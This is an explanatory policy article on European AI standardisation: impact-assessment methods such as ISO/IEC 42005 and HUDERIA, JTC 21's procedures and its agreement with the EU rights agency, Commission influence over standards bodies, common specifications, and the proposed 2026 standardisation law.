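The narrower ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals and society. The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 already required such an assessment but left the method largely open. Under the newer document, the software company would describe the system, its data, where schools will use it and whom it will affect. It would then record the likely benefits, the likely harms and the ways people might misuse the software. The document sets no requirements, so an auditor has no firm rules to certify a company against.

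The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members, starts from rights. Its HUDERIA method assesses risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council adopted the method in 2024 and added a more detailed model in 2025, as its deputy secretary general, Bjørn Berge, told the Seoul summit (Berge, in *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*). Governments and companies can both use it, but the method itself does not bind them. It has four parts:

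- **Context.** The assessors look for features of the system and its setting that could endanger rights, and decide how thorough the rest of the assessment has to be. Software that helps decide who gets into university would deserve more attention than software that marks practice essays.
- **Stakeholders.** They consult the people whom the system could affect.
- **Risk and impact.** They estimate how likely each harm is, how serious it would be, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could reverse it. A school can correct a wrong mark quite easily in June, but not after universities have filled their places.
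- **Mitigation.** They plan how to prevent or reduce the harm and how the people affected can seek a remedy, and they repeat the assessment when circumstances change.

The three methods can complement one another because they start in different places.

| Method | Starting point | Result | Likely blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 | Values that people name when asked | Requirements that engineers can test | A right that nobody in the consultation mentioned |
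| ISO/IEC 42005 | A description of the system and its effects | A documented impact assessment | Harms that the organisation has no wish to look for |
| HUDERIA | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A list of risks and a plan to reduce them | The step from a right to a precise technical test |

HUDERIA has the best claim to democratic legitimacy, because governments negotiated the treaties that protect these rights. It also doesn't rely on a company's idea of what matters. But none of the methods sets a limit on the gap between candidates with and without dyslexia. Unless a law or regulator sets one, the organisation doing the assessment decides how large a gap is acceptable.

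Evidence that these methods improve products is scarce. Much of the research on IEEE 7000 comes from people close to it, such as Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna who helped lead the drafting. Their experience is useful, but an independent trial would be more convincing. Berge reports that the Council of Europe runs training programmes on HUDERIA, including for partners in Asia, Africa and the Americas, but he gives no example of a system that an assessment changed. He also describes HUDERIA as a way to put the Seoul Statement into action, although the method is a year older than the statement. A fairly cheap trial would be to give several teams the same faulty software, have half of them use one of the methods, and count the faults each team finds and fixes.

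### Rights experts join JTC 21

In Europe, standards bodies have made some procedural changes. On 19 January 2026, CEN and CENELEC announced an agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Under the agreement, the agency will advise JTC 21 on fundamental rights and can take part in discussions and submit contributions (CEN-CENELEC, *CEN and CENELEC sign a Memorandum of Understanding with FRA*, 2026). The agreement runs for an initial three years, with annual reviews.

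The agency's role addresses a weakness in JTC 21, which has many engineers but few people who know how courts apply equality law. However, the agency can only advise, and the national standards bodies that vote on the standards can reject its advice.

The agreement also came late. CEN and CENELEC announced it 32 months after the Commission first requested the AI standards in May 2023. By October 2025 they were preparing to release their draft on quality management for public comment, so the experts had written most of that text before the agency's formal role began. The agency had a better chance to influence the draft on bias, which did not open for public comment until October 2026.

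Other efforts are meant to bring in more people. JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness has produced explanatory material, organised workshops, run surveys and issued newsletters. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the High-Level Forum on European Standardisation, which the Commission set up in 2023, has finished a project to raise awareness of AI standards, explain their scope and encourage more people to take part. These efforts can help a charity find out which draft matters to its members, but the charity would still have to find 15 hours a week to work on it.

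### Faster drafting and its cost

While CEN and CENELEC were trying to include more people, they were trying to finish sooner. In October 2025 they made exceptions to their normal procedure. The small group of experts that finishes the six most delayed drafts sends each one to the regular working group only "for information and final comments" before the public enquiry. If the national bodies approve a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC can skip the final vote. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

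Suppose a draft allows the essay software company to report only its overall agreement with examiners. During the enquiry, a disability group asks for separate figures on candidates with dyslexia. Normally, the committee would consider this comment before the final vote. Under the exceptional procedure, CEN and CENELEC can publish the draft without the change if enough national bodies approve it. If the Commission then cites the standard, the company gets its presumption of conformity, and the disability group has to wait for the next version.

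JTC 21 is due to start work on that version immediately after publication. But the Commission says a European standard takes six years to develop on average, so even a revision that took a third as long would leave the fault in place for two years. The Commission could prevent this by refusing to cite the standard, if its officials notice the problem.

The exceptions could also make the agreement with the rights agency less useful. An adviser has most influence while experts are still discussing what a clause should require. If a small group writes the text and the working group sees it only at the final comment stage, the agency may have little time to persuade anyone.

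CEN and CENELEC have a reasonable defence, since they consulted the four EU-funded organisations before deciding and anyone can still comment during the enquiry. Slow drafting also harms the public, because legislators postponed protections for job applicants and borrowers partly for lack of standards. But that postponement came after CEN and CENELEC had adopted the measures, and it weakened the case for skipping steps by leaving more time to deal with comments before publication. CEN and CENELEC described the measures as exceptional and temporary, so the extra time would be a good reason to return to the normal procedure.

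### How the Commission steers the standards bodies

The Commission has also tried to influence the standards more directly. Hennessy and Mügge, political scientists at the University of Amsterdam, identified 11 tactics that the EU can use to control private standards bodies. These include legal powers, such as deciding which organisations can write harmonised standards, and softer methods, such as funding, public statements and taking part in discussions.

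The best-documented case is ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications. In 2022 the European Commission complained that some multinationals had more votes there than the bodies that represent all interested parties. The EU then changed the law so that only national standards bodies can decide on standards the Commission requests. ETSI changed its rules, and the Commission gave it only a secondary role in the AI standards. These changes reduced the formal power of large companies, although their employees can still join national delegations.

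The evidence on JTC 21 is less clear. Formally, the Commission cannot interfere with the content of a standard once the standards bodies have accepted its request. Hennessy and Mügge nevertheless understand that Commission officials have intervened in both JTC 21 and SC 42 when drafts departed from the AI Act. They base this on interviews with two members of JTC 21 and on the investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory. They warn that the claim rests on few sources and is hard to verify, so they list this tactic as "not observed" in their summary.

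Their wider study draws on more than 50 documents and ten off-the-record interviews from October 2024 to March 2025. They mostly interviewed people who were willing to talk, and other researchers cannot check what those people said. The interviews also took place before the agreement with the rights agency and the decision to speed up drafting.

Official statements support part of the account. The Commission has acknowledged that its involvement is unusual, and a presentation published by the Council of the EU describes the Commission's AI Office as an active participant in the working groups that continuously assesses whether the drafts meet the request. This is good evidence that officials are involved, but there is little public evidence that they changed a particular clause. JTC 21's rejection of ISO's definition of risk suited the Commission, but it could have come from the committee's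 own members. Hennessy and Mügge report that members questioned the definition themselves. One Commission policymaker told them that officials succeed in working groups through knowledge and good arguments, and that political pressure does not work.

### The risk to independence

Steering by the Commission could bring the standards closer to the law, but Hennessy and Mügge warn that it could also damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation. Standards bodies depend on experts they don't pay and on companies that use most standards by choice. If these experts and companies expect the Commission to overrule them, they may stop contributing. CEN and CENELEC also need the cooperation of ISO and IEC, many of whose members are outside Europe.

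Hennessy and Mügge cite press reports that the decision to speed up the AI drafts raised concerns among national bodies in Europe and the United States and damaged trust between the European and international organisations. Nobody has shown that the Commission pressed CEN and CENELEC into the decision, but Hennessy and Mügge say that doing so would have gone well beyond its formal role.

The committees' independence is not always worth protecting, however, since the Commission at least answers to an elected parliament and the committees do not. The bigger problem is that the Commission influences them in confidential meetings. The transparency the European Ombudsman has asked for would make it easier to hold both the committees and the Commission's officials responsible for what they do.

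### Common specifications as a fallback

The Commission can also write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications". Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows this if the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not comply with the request or that "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns". In each case, the Commission can act only if no suitable harmonised standard is already cited or due within a reasonable time.

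Following a common specification gives a provider the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. Providers who don't follow the specification must show that their own solution is at least as good. Common specifications could close part of the gap in the essay example. If a harmonised standard required only an overall figure, the Commission could refuse to cite it and write a specification that required separate results for candidates with dyslexia.

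The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends using common specifications to address safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards miss. The European Commission would have a stronger mandate than a technical committee to decide such questions, but it would face the same measurement problems. Its officials would still have to choose which fairness metric to require and how large a gap between groups to allow, and they might have less technical help.

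Companies object to wider use of the power. In July 2025, industry groups responded to a separate proposal on common specifications in EU product law. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) warns of "a parallel structure" that would undermine the partnership between public authorities and private standards bodies. The groups also describe industry as the main contributor to European standards, so they could lose influence if the Commission writes more rules itself.

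Their concern about duplication has support from outside industry. The Swedish National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), a government agency, warns in *Common Specifications* that introducing more of these specifications before the EU reforms its standards system could cause fragmentation and uncertainty. It also points to an unresolved copyright problem. The Commission may want to reuse text from an international standard, for example, but standards bodies sell those documents.

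Most of the argument is therefore about how readily the Commission should use the power. In a text on appliances and fittings, the European Parliament describes common specifications as a last resort for an urgent concern. If the Parliament believed a specification did not fully meet the law's requirements, it could send the Commission a detailed explanation, but the Commission would decide whether to change the specification. Under the AI Act, the missed deadline met one of the conditions for using the power, but the EU's legislators postponed the rules instead.

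### The proposed standardisation law

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace Regulation 1025/2012, which governs the whole European standards system. Adach, writing for the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, explains that the 2012 law has struggled with fast-moving technologies such as software, and that the legal status of harmonised standards has become uncertain. The table lists the main changes, as described by EUbusiness and *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026), and gives a possible drawback of each.

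| Proposed change | Problem it addresses | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer deadlines for standards that the Commission requests | Delay | Volunteers have less time to read drafts |
| Use of interim documents to support conformity while a standard is unfinished | Delay | Companies may rely on a text that few people have checked |
| Wider use of specifications from other organisations | Delay and missing expertise | Those organisations may be less open to civil society |
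| Stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities | Unequal participation | A right to attend doesn't pay for the time |
| New transparency and accountability requirements | Closed procedures | Their value depends on whether they cover drafts and experts' employers |
| Free access to standards developed under EU law | Standards that people have to buy | Readers see only the finished text |
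| An expert centre for "strategic steering" | Weak coordination | More political influence on technical work |

The Commission proposes online collections where anyone could read the standards for free. This would be the clearest gain for the public, because it would turn the Court of Justice's ruling on four toy safety standards into a general rule. A parent could check the rules for essay software without filing a request or paying for a copy.

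Consumer groups want the law to address who makes value choices. ANEC says standards should remain a technical tool that follows political decisions. In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (CEN-CENELEC), it asks for clearer standardisation requests and wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that harmonised standards comply with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. ANEC would also replace the outside consultants who assess standards in many fields with a permanent multidisciplinary team of experts inside the Commission. For the AI Act, the Commission already does this assessment itself.

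*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends that the law identify subjects for which the EU may not rely on standards at all, such as the definition of ethical values or fundamental rights. It also recommends an independent check on new product laws, to make sure that legislators do not leave lawmaking to the standards bodies. These measures would address the problem before it reached the standards committees. For example, if legislators had to decide what level of risk to job applicants was acceptable, JTC 21 could concentrate on how to measure it. But legislators often use vague words because they can't agree on precise ones, so banning them from delegating a question might leave it unanswered.

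The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposal, and interested groups are trying to change it. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* of 3 December 2026, three organisations that represent small businesses welcomed the proposal's aims but called for stronger representation of their members. The Commission's request for AI standards expires on 28 February 2027, so CEN and CENELEC will probably write most of the first AI standards under the 2012 law.
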